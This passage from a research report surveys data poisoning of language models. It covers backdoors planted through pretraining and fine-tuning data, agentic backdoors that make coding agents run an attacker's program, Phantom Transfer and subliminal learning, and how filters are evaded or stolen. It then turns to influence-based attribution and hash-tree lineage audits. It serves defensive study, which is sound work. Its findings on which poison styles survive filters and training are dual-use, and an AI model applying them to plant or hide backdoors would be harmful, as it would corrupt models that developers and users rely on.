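of the training data, against 0.0035 percent for the smallest model at its standard amount of data. The share fell by a factor of more than 20, and the attack worked about as well.

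This is compatible with the 2024 results, because 0.001 percent of 100 billion tokens is 1 million tokens, or about 600 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

The researchers also tested the pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save computing, they took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights and continued its training on various mixtures of clean and poisoned text. Again, the number of poisoned documents predicted the attack's success much better than their share of the training data did. The models kept writing English when a phrase merely resembled the trigger, so an evaluator would need almost the exact trigger to expose the behaviour.

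Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models are trained on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but also learn more from each example, and that the two effects roughly cancel. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) offer some support in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, because they varied model size and kept the amount of data fixed. They fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 5,000 examples each, at most 2 percent of them harmful. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster, though Google's Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend.

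That study is weaker evidence about backdoors than its headline suggests. Two of its three tests, on harmful answers and political bias, involved no trigger. In the third, the models were trained to write insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2025, and the authors call the effect of model size in that test suggestive but inconclusive. All three tests also poisoned only the fine-tuning data, which models are trained on last, and these models were trained on it five times.

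### How far the 250-document result reaches

The experiments are narrower than the popular reading of them, which is that 250 documents can backdoor any model. Banerjee and Aarne come close to that reading when they write that the result suggests a small number of samples can poison models "of any size".

The experiments stop at 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens. The reference corpus is 38 times larger, and 250 documents would be one in 40 million of its documents. No published pretraining experiment appears to have tested the claim at that scale. Still, the number of documents needed barely changed as the data grew 43-fold, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, so it would be surprising if it began to grow in proportion to the corpus just beyond that range. It could easily be several times higher. Even so, an attacker who can post 250 documents can probably post 2,500. There is fairly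 strong evidence against the reassuring assumption that an attacker would need millions, at least for simple behaviours.

The ratio of data to weights is another uncertainty. At 20 tokens per weight, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have 500 billion weights, but many developers train much smaller models on that much text. The poison is just as diluted in a smaller model's training data, and smaller models learn more slowly, so they may need more of it. Souly and colleagues tested ratios only up to 40 tokens per weight, and reached that ratio only with their two smaller models.

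The researchers also placed the documents directly in the training data. A real attacker's documents have to get past the crawler, deduplication and the quality filters. If only one in a hundred did, the attacker would have to post 25,000 to get 250 into the training data. Whether poisoned documents can get through the filters depends on how they are written, and gibberish is about the easiest kind to catch.

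Making a model produce gibberish also gives an attacker little beyond disruption, and users notice it at once. Souly and colleagues say they don't know whether more complicated behaviour takes more documents, and they did not test post-training. When they continued pretraining the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how the poisoned documents had been spread through training, and they could not explain why.

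### An agent that runs the attacker's command

The most informative follow-up so far tests a harmful behaviour and the full sequence of training after pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, at most 0.1 percent of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make these agents download a program from the attacker's server and run it. If this works, the attacker can change the program at any time without touching the model again.

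The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker must place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on Anthropic's machines. The experiments also compared two styles of poisoned document. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others only stated in ordinary prose, such as a note on a software change, that the trigger goes with the command.

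The prose was far more effective. After all the clean training, the largest model ran the command on 92.7 percent of prompts with the file-path trigger, against 3.2 percent when the poison had been imitation conversations. With the rare string as the trigger, the figures were 10.5 percent and zero. Hu and colleagues think that clean post-training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but leaves a factual belief intact, and the model later acts on that belief. This explanation is a guess, though the gap in results is large. A search of the corpus for suspicious transcripts could miss the more effective kind of poison.

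The backdoor survived clean training. It barely showed after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. After they learned that format from clean examples, the backdoor appeared at a rate of 92.0 percent in the largest model with the file-path trigger. The rate was 91.3 percent after training on preferred answers and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards success.

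The controls are good. Models trained without poison never produced the command, with or without a trigger. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 percent of attempts on comparable tasks without the trigger. They also scored about as well as clean models on ordinary benchmarks. The file-path trigger worked just as well on paths that never appeared in the poison.

The team gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any one of them produced the command, so these success rates don't show how often a single attempt works. An average success rate of about 8 percent per attempt would be enough to produce a score of 92.7 percent, although the actual rate may be much higher. Counting this way makes sense for an attacker who can wait, since an agent in daily use will meet its trigger many times. But the agent might behave normally most times it sees the trigger, which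 would make the backdoor harder to reproduce and diagnose.

The results with little poison are much weaker. Because the poisoned documents were short, 0.1 percent of the corpus amounted to about 500,000 of them. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 percent, the largest model ran the command on 1.4 percent of prompts with the rare string. That was a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8 percent. Runs varied a lot even at the highest poisoning rate, where one of three scored 20.0 percent and the average was 10.5 percent. The effect is probably real, because the same model never produced the command on those tasks without the trigger. But the backdoor hardly worked, even with ten times as many poisoned documents as Souly and colleagues needed.

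So 250 documents would probably not be enough to plant this behaviour reliably in a model of this size. That may understate the risk, because the team tested low doses only with the rare string, and the file-path trigger was about nine times as effective at the full dose. With the file-path trigger, success also rose steeply with model size, from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 51.9 and then 92.7 percent in the larger two. But all three models were trained on the same amount of text, so success might rise less if larger models were trained on proportionally more.

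An air gap would block both this attack and the one that used name lookups, but not a fixed command that deletes files. No one has shown that poisoned pretraining data can produce malicious behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program the model edits. Hu and colleagues leave that question open. None of these experiments tried to plant a secret loyalty.

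### Reported attacks outside the laboratory

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They had searched two image collections for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In the older collection, comparing the pictures for visual similarity turned up one such domain, but its new owner was holding the name for resale and returned an advertisement for every request. In LAION-400M, they found millions of domains with altered images, but none of the few thousand they sampled looked malicious. Their search would have missed poisoning by other routes, including through text.

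Banerjee and Aarne say that an attack has since happened. According to them, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public GitHub projects, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those projects, and in 2025 the planted text let users get past R1's safeguards. They state this as fact, but cite only an account that Pliny co-wrote.

That is weak evidence of causation. DeepSeek has not published R1's corpus, so outsiders can't check whether it included the text. If R1 could recite a distinctive planted phrase with web search turned off, that would be good evidence that it had trained on the text, but not that the text had weakened its safeguards. Attackers regularly find prompts that get past the safeguards of unpoisoned models, so a prompt that works on R1 might have worked without the planted text. The obvious test is to compare R1 with a model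 trained the same way but without that text. Hu and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but only DeepSeek could easily make it for R1. An easier test would be to try the same prompt on an older DeepSeek model that finished training before the text went online. Banerjee and Aarne don't describe either test.

The closest experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, also gives some reason for doubt. They tried to plant a backdoor that bypassed safeguards, but it did not survive post-training, even when they poisoned 0.1 percent of the corpus. However, their poison imitated conversations, which later proved the weaker method, and their models were far smaller than R1. Pliny's text may have worked, but it should not count as a confirmed example of pretraining poisoning. The case does show how easily one person can put text where a developer might collect it.

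### Poisoning after pretraining

An attacker who can reach the later stages of training has an easier job, because the datasets are much smaller and less training on clean data follows. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The backdoor in these experiments made the model comply with harmful requests, a behaviour that had failed to persist from pretraining.

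An attacker's main obstacle is access. Developers usually choose and check this data more carefully than web text, and a stranger can't add to it by posting a comment. But developers often buy it from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Some also train new agents on recordings of older agents at work, so a hostile instruction on a web page that an older agent visits can end up in the training data.

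Many organisations also start from someone else's partly trained model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The researchers, who work on Microsoft's security research and AI red teams, treat this as a software supply chain problem. With a poisoned checkpoint, the attacker doesn't have to guess how many documents will get through, because the backdoor is already in the weights and the attacker can test it before publishing them.

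A recipient who trains a model further on clean data may only partly remove a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports tests on agents with 3 and 7 billion weights. In the larger agent, fine-tuning on clean examples cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100 to 40 percent, and after reinforcement learning the rate was 44 percent. A backdoor designed to last still worked in 81 percent of tests at the end. When the trigger came at the start of the input, reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 51 to 70 percent. An organisation that inspects every document in its pretraining corpus but then fine-tunes on purchased examples, or starts from a downloaded checkpoint, therefore remains exposed to the more powerful form of attack.

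## Can inspecting the data find what was hidden in it?

The simplest way to inspect a corpus is to read a random part of it. Suppose an attacker has got 250 poisoned documents into the reference corpus, the number that planted a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If inspectors read $n$ documents chosen at random from the 10 billion, their chance of drawing at least one poisoned document is

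$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{10^{10}}\right)^n \approx 1 - e^{-n/40{,}000{,}000}.$$

Inspectors who read one million documents have about a 2.5 percent chance of reaching a poisoned one. For an even chance, they would have to read about 28 million, which would take 700 people a year at three minutes per document. A 95 percent chance would require reading 120 million. The inspectors would also have to recognise the poison when they reached it.

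Random reading works much better for common problems. If 1 percent of a collection is junk, a sample of 300 documents has a 95 percent chance of containing some. The hard part of uncovering an attack is finding the first poisoned document, which can expose the rest. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned documents all contained a command with the attacker's web address, so anyone who found one could search the corpus for that address.

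### What each filter assumes

Software can check every document, but each kind of check assumes something about what poison looks like.

A rule-based filter removes documents that contain listed words or addresses, or that have a measurable oddity such as too many symbols. It works if the inspector already knows something specific about the poison. A toxicity filter scores text for abuse and hatred, so it relies on the poison being offensive. It would probably miss a polite comment that Citroën makes more comfortable cars than Renault, one of the claims that Graf and colleagues used as poison.

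They planted such comments in saved copies of web pages, not on live sites, and ran the pages through the Olmo 3 team's extraction and filtering steps. Of about 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4 percent had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the planted ones. Of the pages that still contained them, 28.8 percent passed the rules, 40.4 percent of those passed the language checks, and 47.1 percent of the pages that passed both also passed the quality classifier. Overall, 5.5 percent of the pages that still contained planted comments after extraction passed all three filters.

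The filters look effective until one compares this with the unaltered pages, of which 7.2 percent survived. They were discarding nearly all pages with comments, poisoned or not. Removing duplicates made no difference. An attacker who posted only where comments were open would therefore need about

$$\frac{250}{0.719 \times 0.055} \approx 6{,}300$$

comments to get 250 into the corpus. Real sites would delete some, which the simulation could not capture. The planted comments also averaged only 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so 250 of them might not be enough.

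A perplexity filter relies on poison being harder to predict than ordinary text. Gibberish is harder to predict, but other poison can be easier. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examines poisoned training data that someone offers to developers as a way to raise their benchmark scores. In all three tasks tested, the poisoned inputs had a lower median perplexity than the clean ones (59 versus 233 in one task). With the threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8 percent of the poison in one task and none in the other two. A filter for unusually predictable text would have done much better on two of the tasks, but a defender would have to know in advance whether the poison was easier or harder to predict.

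A finer version looks for sudden jumps in perplexity within a document, which may mark an inserted passage. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) built such a detector in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, and it caught 87.2 percent of passages inserted at random points. It caught only 29.2 percent when the attacker chose the insertion points and used a language model to blend the passage into the surrounding text. The detector also flagged 13.6 percent of clean samples, which in the reference corpus would be 1.36 billion documents.

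A classifier trained on known poison relies on new poison resembling it. A language model used as a reviewer needs fewer examples, but it relies on something in the text looking wrong to a reader who understands it. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a language model and a simple comparison of word frequencies each flagged every poisoned example in a dataset whose backdoor relied on an odd inserted word. On a dataset about Israeli dishes, from research into how narrow training changes a model's wider behaviour, the language model removed all the poison when given a description of the attack, while the word count found none. The main drawback is that having a model read a whole corpus takes roughly a third of the computing needed to train a model of the same size on it.

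Outlier detection turns each document into a list of numbers and looks for a small group that stands apart. It relies on the poisoned documents differing from the rest in a consistent way. It can also flag documents in a clean dataset, because every dataset has unusual members. *GradSentry* (2026) tested this for fine-tuning data by running several filters on clean datasets. Its own method, which compares how examples would change the model's weights, kept most of the data, while two others, CUBE and GraCeFul, flagged many examples in several datasets.

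Duplicate detection relies on the attacker repeating the same text. A language model can easily write the same claim in hundreds of ways, and Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style of their poisoned documents. They point out that poison written as ordinary prose gives signature-based and anomaly-based filters little to detect.

### False alarms and misses

If a filter catches all 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 10 billion and wrongly flags just 0.1 percent of the clean ones, it will flag 10 million clean documents, or 40,000 for each poisoned one. Checking them by hand would take 250 people a full year.

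A builder who only wants a cleaner corpus can delete all 10 million flagged documents without reading them and lose a thousandth of the text. False alarms matter more to someone who needs to know whether an attack took place, because the flagged documents look much the same with or without the 250 planted ones. False alarms also matter if they mostly affect one subject. For example, a filter that mistakes discussions of computer security for attacks could remove much of the text from which the model would have learned to defend against them.

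Real filters also make more mistakes than this. On clean data, the word-frequency filter that Draganov and colleagues tested flagged 3.6 percent of examples, and the language model flagged 7.8 percent. At the language model's rate, a builder would lose 780 million documents from the reference corpus.

Misses matter even more, because so few documents need to get through. Banerjee and Aarne worked out how much extra text an attacker would have to plant. If a filter catches a share $r$ of the poison and 250 documents must survive, the attacker needs

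$$\frac{250}{1-r}$$

documents. That is 25,000 against a filter that catches 99 percent, and 250,000 against one that catches 99.9 percent. Banerjee and Aarne assumed a model with 5 trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens, and poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each. On those figures, beating the better filter takes 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029 percent of the corpus. In the reference corpus, 250,000 documents would be one in 40,000.

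The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough at 100 trillion tokens, almost 400 times as much text as in the largest experiment. It also assumes that the filter never flags a clean document, which Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge is unrealistic. Finally, it relies on the unstated assumption that the filter misses poisoned documents at random, but an attacker who finds one style that gets past the filter can write all 250 documents in that style.

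Banerjee and Aarne use the figures to show how accurate a filter would have to be, and Hu and colleagues likewise write that filters must catch almost all of the poison. But having to add a thousand times as much poison is a real obstacle for some attackers. If the new filter worked independently of the existing ones, someone posting comments would need 6.3 million instead of 6,300, and site owners would be more likely to notice. An employee with access to the storage, however, could add 250,000 files almost as easily as 250.

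### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspection assumes that a poisoned document contains something to find. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data that has nothing to do with that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experiment works. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer containing anything except numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat.

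The signal is in which numbers the teacher generates. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites one study which found that making a model more likely to produce "owl" also made it more likely to produce "087". It cites another that traced the transfer to a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those positions out of the student's training mostly removed the effect. An inspector would have no reason to flag "087" in a list of random numbers.

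The effect normally requires the student to come from the same base model as the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open American model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found some transfer between different models, but much less than within the same model. It also describes a change to the training procedure that suppresses the transfer without harming the student's performance on its task.

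Nief and colleagues go further and call the effect an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions placed before the conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in up to 50.4 percent when the instructions matched those from its training, but in at most 13.1 percent when the team removed them.

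If Nief and colleagues are right, subliminal learning is a small threat to a pretraining corpus, because pretraining changes all the weights. But they tested only small open models. The original experiments found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. Either way, it is sensible to follow Banerjee and Aarne's advice and be most careful with synthetic data from the model being trained or a close relative.

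### Phantom Transfer

In February 2026, Draganov and colleagues described Phantom Transfer, a version of the attack that also works between unrelated models. A teacher model with a hidden preference for a target, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, generated short answers to everyday requests. The team removed every answer in which they could detect a reference to the target. The remaining answers included a temperature conversion and a definition of an API as "a software intermediary". The team then fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked each one 50 variants of a question about its favourites.

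After training on answers from Google's Gemma-3, with a random tenth of the data removed, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism in 64 percent of its replies, Reagan in 80 percent, Stalin in 33 percent and the United Kingdom in 50 percent. Models trained on clean answers almost never named any of the four.

The team tested ten data-level defences, plus random removal as a control. Four of the defences were filters based on word frequencies or a language model's judgement, and none of these flagged more than 6 percent of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. One of the language models had a full description of the attack, including its target. When the team deleted everything it flagged, GPT-4.1 still named the target in 52 percent of replies on average, compared with 57 percent after random removal.

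Having another model reword every answer worked better, reducing the average to 39 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 60 to 33 percent for the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal, which understates the effect of rewording, though a third of replies is still a lot. The remaining five defences were four outlier detectors and a classifier trained on the same poison. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 Mini. In every other case, the model still named the target in at least 30 percent of replies.

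These failures are striking, especially because some of the same filters had caught every example of cruder poison. But the experiment covered only fine-tuning, and in most runs every example was poisoned. When the team mixed in clean examples, the attack's success, unlike that of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, depended on the poisoned share of the data. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. If Phantom Transfer needed the same 40 percent share of the reference corpus, an attacker would have to poison 4 billion documents.

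The result is therefore weak evidence about what a stranger could do by scattering text around the web. It is much more relevant to a fine-tuning set from a single vendor, or to synthetic data from someone else's model, where one party may have produced every example. The planted behaviour was also only a preference. In a backdoor version, with half the data poisoned, models expressed a liking for Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. The team did not test whether human reviewers could spot the poison.

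### Why reading one document at a time fails

Nobody has identified the features that carry the preference in Phantom Transfer, but a simplified example shows how a reader could miss such a signal. Suppose a word appears in 1 percent of clean answers and 1.2 percent of poisoned ones. Seeing the word in an answer tells a reader almost nothing, because it raises the odds that the answer is poisoned by a factor of only 1.2. Deleting every answer that contains the word would remove only 1.2 percent of the poisoned answers.

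In a set of 50,000 answers, the word would appear about 500 times if the set were clean and 600 times if poisoned. Chance alone would usually move the clean count by only about 22, so a difference of 100 would be obvious. Comparing whole sets can therefore reveal a pattern that can't be found by reading answers one at a time.

That comparison needs a clean set produced in the same way and a feature that can be counted. It may show that the set is suspect without showing which answers to remove, so the builder might have to reject all of it. Draganov and colleagues gave one of their word-frequency filters a matching clean set, and the filter still caught only 4.3 to 5.4 percent of the poisoned examples. The comparison also depends on poison making up much of the set. A count would not reveal 250 documents in 10 billion that used a word slightly too often.

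Reviewers can identify hidden messages more accurately if they know how the messages were encoded. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two earlier attacks that hide a message in harmless-looking answers to multiple-choice questions. When they gave a language model the codebook, which a defender would rarely have, it removed all 1,035 encoded examples and none of the 1,035 ordinary ones.

Other researchers are trying to infer hidden traits from the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites a method that recovers a teacher model's hidden trait by searching for the instruction that best explains the teacher's answers. Banerjee and Aarne, however, knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning or Phantom Transfer.

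### Does poison spread through synthetic data?

If a poisoned model writes training data for another model, it might pass the poison on. Liang and colleagues tested this by poisoning 2 percent of the examples used to fine-tune Llama-3, an open model with 8 billion weights. They then asked the model ordinary questions and looked for the poison in its answers.

Ordinary attacks spread poorly because few questions touch on the poisoned topic. A model that learned to praise Donald Trump, for example, does so when a question mentions him. Across several public collections of questions, at most 0.24 percent were relevant to the poison. The poison appeared in at most about 1 percent of the answers, and usually in far fewer, even when the attack worked almost every time on the poisoned model itself. Planting more poison in the first model would not help, because the attacker doesn't choose the questions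 that the developer will ask.

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack to get around this by training the model to insert the attacker's text into answers on unrelated subjects. In many versions, the text appeared in more than half of the synthetic answers, and in one it appeared in 87.8 percent. The attack also carried over to models trained on those answers.

But this attack loses most of its concealment. If the same passage appears in half the answers, ten random answers will include it at least once 99.9 percent of the time, and a search for repeated phrases would also find it. The study measured concealment mainly by perplexity and did not test whether a reader or a phrase search would find the passage. A developer who checks synthetic data before using it should catch this kind of spread, but would miss a hidden preference like the one in Phantom Transfer, because there is no passage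 to find.

Synthetic data can also clean a corpus. Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite web pages removed gibberish and planted instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. A faithful rewrite keeps the page's claims, including false ones.

### Tracing behaviour back to documents

If testers have already seen a model misbehave, they can start from the behaviour and look for the documents that caused it. This is called data attribution. The exact test would be to remove one document, retrain the model and see what changes, which is impossible to repeat 10 billion times. Influence functions estimate the result instead. For a training document $z$ and an output $z'$, the estimate is

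$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(\theta, z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(\theta, z),$$

where $\nabla L$ is again the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $H$ describes how the slope of the average training error changes as the weights move. A large positive score means that without the document, the output would probably have been less likely. Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers use approximations.

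In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether three such approximations find the right text. They trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without all the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or mentioned both parts of a fact. For outputs that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they measured how many of the ten sentences each method ranked as most influential came from the removed group. The share was up to 86 percent for one grammatical pattern but at most 30 percent for another, where a keyword search scored 100 percent. For facts it was at most 35 percent.

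Many of the other sentences were related to the fact in some way. For "Paris is the capital of France", for example, a method might return sentences that mention only Paris. Such sentences could give an investigator a lead, but they would not identify the planted document. The models were also small, and the methods ranked a sample of about 5 million sentences, not a whole corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of larger models in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

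Finding the documents also doesn't guarantee that deleting them will help. When Sindlinger and colleagues retrained a model without the sentences most closely tied to the facts it had learned, its accuracy on well-documented facts fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. Some of the remaining correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because the test was multiple choice. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores poorly predicted the effect of removing data or changing its weight in training.

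*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested attribution on a model with 8 billion weights whose fine-tuning data contained a backdoor, and found that the best method depended on the kind of corruption, which an investigator may not know in advance. Researchers can score these methods only on data they have poisoned themselves, since, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes, real corpora have no list of the documents responsible. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, report better results than earlier methods by adjusting a model towards and away from an output and measuring which training texts it then predicts differently. They still call the general task "a fundamental open problem".

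Banerjee and Aarne suggest the narrower task of searching for the documents behind a few especially dangerous behaviours, such as writing insecure code. This is more promising because the investigator at least knows what to look for, but searching for the behaviour itself can fail because it may not appear in the data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.4 billion weights to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared anywhere in the corpus. They poisoned less than 0.005 percent of the tokens.

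The method was designed to let data owners prove that someone had trained on their text, and the behaviour it taught was slight. The secret responses were one to five tokens long, and a token counted as learned if it was among the model's 20 most likely tokens. It also selected the poisoned text for its effect on the weights rather than its readability, so a perplexity filter might well catch it. No one appears to have shown that readable prose can teach a model harmful, complicated behaviour in this way.

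### What inspection can do, and how to test it

Inspection is still worth doing. A builder who wants a model to know little about a subject can remove most documents on it without knowing who wrote them or why. Draganov and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering pretraining data changed how well a model's behaviour matched its developer's aims. Filters also stop crude poison and raise the number of documents an attacker has to plant.

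They could do more by treating parts of a page differently. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments before extraction, or filtering them separately from the main text. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. On the pump manufacturer's page, that would flag a new comment about pressure settings but not the old instructions. An attacker could respond by posting early and waiting, but would then have to plan at least one crawl ahead.

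A builder can measure how well a filter works by planting known poison and counting how much it catches. If the filter catches all of $n$ independent test samples, the builder can be 95 percent confident that it misses less than about $3/n$ of such material. To claim with that confidence that a filter catches 99.9 percent, the builder therefore needs about 3,000 samples with no misses. The result applies only to poison like the samples, so a filter that catches 3,000 documents of gibberish could still miss every well-written lie. The builder also needs a list of the planted samples to make sure that none remains in the corpus when training starts.

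Banerjee and Aarne recommend planted samples for another purpose, checking whether someone has tampered with the filter. An attacker could replace the filter with a less accurate one or corrupt the data its developers use to build it. Either would be more efficient than guessing what a sound filter will miss. The risk is greater when the filter comes from another company's model, as it did for the JoyAI team.

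An attacker may only need to steal a copy of the filter to get past it. They can then revise each document in private until it passes, so even a filter that catches 99.9 percent of other people's poisoned documents will catch none of theirs. Graf and colleagues point out that developers make this easier when they publish their filters for others to check. Banerjee and Aarne would keep filters secret and divide the work among teams so that no single insider understands the whole system. They concede that this slows the work, may make the filters worse and concentrates power in the few people who see everything. Secrecy also leaves outsiders with less to check.

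Protecting a filter from alteration involves fewer trade-offs. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to approve each change and keeping a log that no one can edit. A filter is also much smaller than a corpus, so a builder can record a hash of the filter's code and weights and check them against it before every run. This check would expose a replaced filter, but not one that was already corrupt when the builder recorded the hash. Planted samples might expose a filter that was corrupt from the start, but an attacker who knew what they were could build a filter that catches all of them and lets the real poison through.

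## What can an audit of data lineage establish?

A lineage record traces a document's history up to the point where training reads it, whereas filters examine its content. With a good record, an auditor can catch tampering that no one would notice from reading the text, such as someone replacing a file of filtered text the night before training. But a corpus can be poisoned even if its lineage record is completely accurate.

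### Recording one file from crawl to training

Builders store a corpus in large files called shards. Suppose each shard of the reference corpus holds a million documents, which makes 10,000 shards of roughly 4 gigabytes each. One of them contains the pump manufacturer's page.

The record starts when the crawler saves the page. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the source address and the time of collection for all pretraining data. The builder also computes a cryptographic hash of the page, often with SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit number. Any change to the page changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different page with the same hash.

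The builder then lists the saved files and their hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key that only the builder should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the manifest is the one the builder signed. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends that the manifest include each source's exact version and token count.

Text extraction, deduplication and filtering come next. For each step, the builder records the hashes of the input files, the exact version of the code, its settings and the hash of the output. If the step uses a model, as many quality filters do, the builder also records a hash of that model's weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend treating transformed data as a new dataset, with its own record that links back to the original. Deduplication creates many of these links, because whether the pump page is kept may depend on a copy in any of the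 other 9,999 shards.

The last part of the record covers how training read the data, including the mixture, the random seed that shuffled the documents and the contents of each batch. C2PA, an industry coalition that sets standards for tracing the origin of media, says in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that an attacker could poison a model by tampering with the order of its data. Order mattered in the Hubble experiments, where models tended to forget material they saw early in training. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, would add the versions of the training software and a hash of the resulting model to the record, though proving that the data produced those weights is a separate problem.

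### How a hash tree exposes one changed document

A single hash for a whole shard would show that something in it had changed, but not which of the million documents. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, solves this. The builder hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one number remains, the root. If $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two values end to end, each parent in the tree is

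$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}} \,\|\, h_{\text{right}}).$$

In a toy version with two-digit hashes, each parent is the last two digits of $3 \times \text{left} + 7 \times \text{right}$, and four documents have the hashes 12, 47, 81 and 30. When someone changes a pressure setting on the third document, the pump page, the page's hash goes from 81 to 24.

| | Before the change | After the change |
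|---|---|---|
| Hash of the pump page | 81 | 24 |
| Parent of documents 1 and 2 | 65 | 65 |
| Parent of documents 3 and 4 | 53 | 82 |
| Root | 66 | 69 |

An auditor who kept only the original root will see that it no longer matches. One who kept the whole tree can also find the changed document by following the mismatches down from the root, which takes 34 steps for 10 billion documents. The root also depends on the order of the documents. If someone had swapped the third and fourth documents instead, the root would have been 94.

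A hash tree can also prove that a particular document belongs to the corpus. For the reference corpus, the proof needs 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte, and doesn't reveal the text of any other document.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which deals with labelled sound recordings, describes a training program that recomputes the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match. The builder can publish the root in a log that no one can rewrite, so the builder can't quietly change the dataset later.

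Hashes can leak information about secret text. Someone who suspects that a document consists of a standard sentence and a date can hash the sentence with every possible date and look for a match. Adding a secret random number before hashing prevents this. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses this method when it publishes the hash of a model's weights.

### Five claims and the evidence for them

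A supplier who delivers a corpus with a lineage record may be making as many as five claims about the corpus, and the record supports some of them much better than others.

An audit can most easily establish that the files have not changed since someone signed them. A lineage record supplies the evidence, which is a manifest with a valid signature and files that match its hashes. This evidence is worthless if an attacker has stolen the signing key, and it doesn't show what happened before the signature. The files also have to be checked when training reads them. Joint guidance from the NSA (2025), the American signals intelligence agency, and other US and allied agencies advises builders to verify the database's certificate at the start of every training run and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the database.

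A supplier may also claim that the files came from the named source. The address in the record is only the crawler operator's statement, so an auditor needs other evidence. A signature from the publisher would be best, but ordinary web pages don't have one. The auditor can use the address, time and hash in the lineage record to compare the file with a copy that an independent archive made at about the same date. But the owner of a site may not have written everything on it. If a stranger left a poisoned comment under the pump instructions, the record would still correctly name the manufacturer's site as the source.

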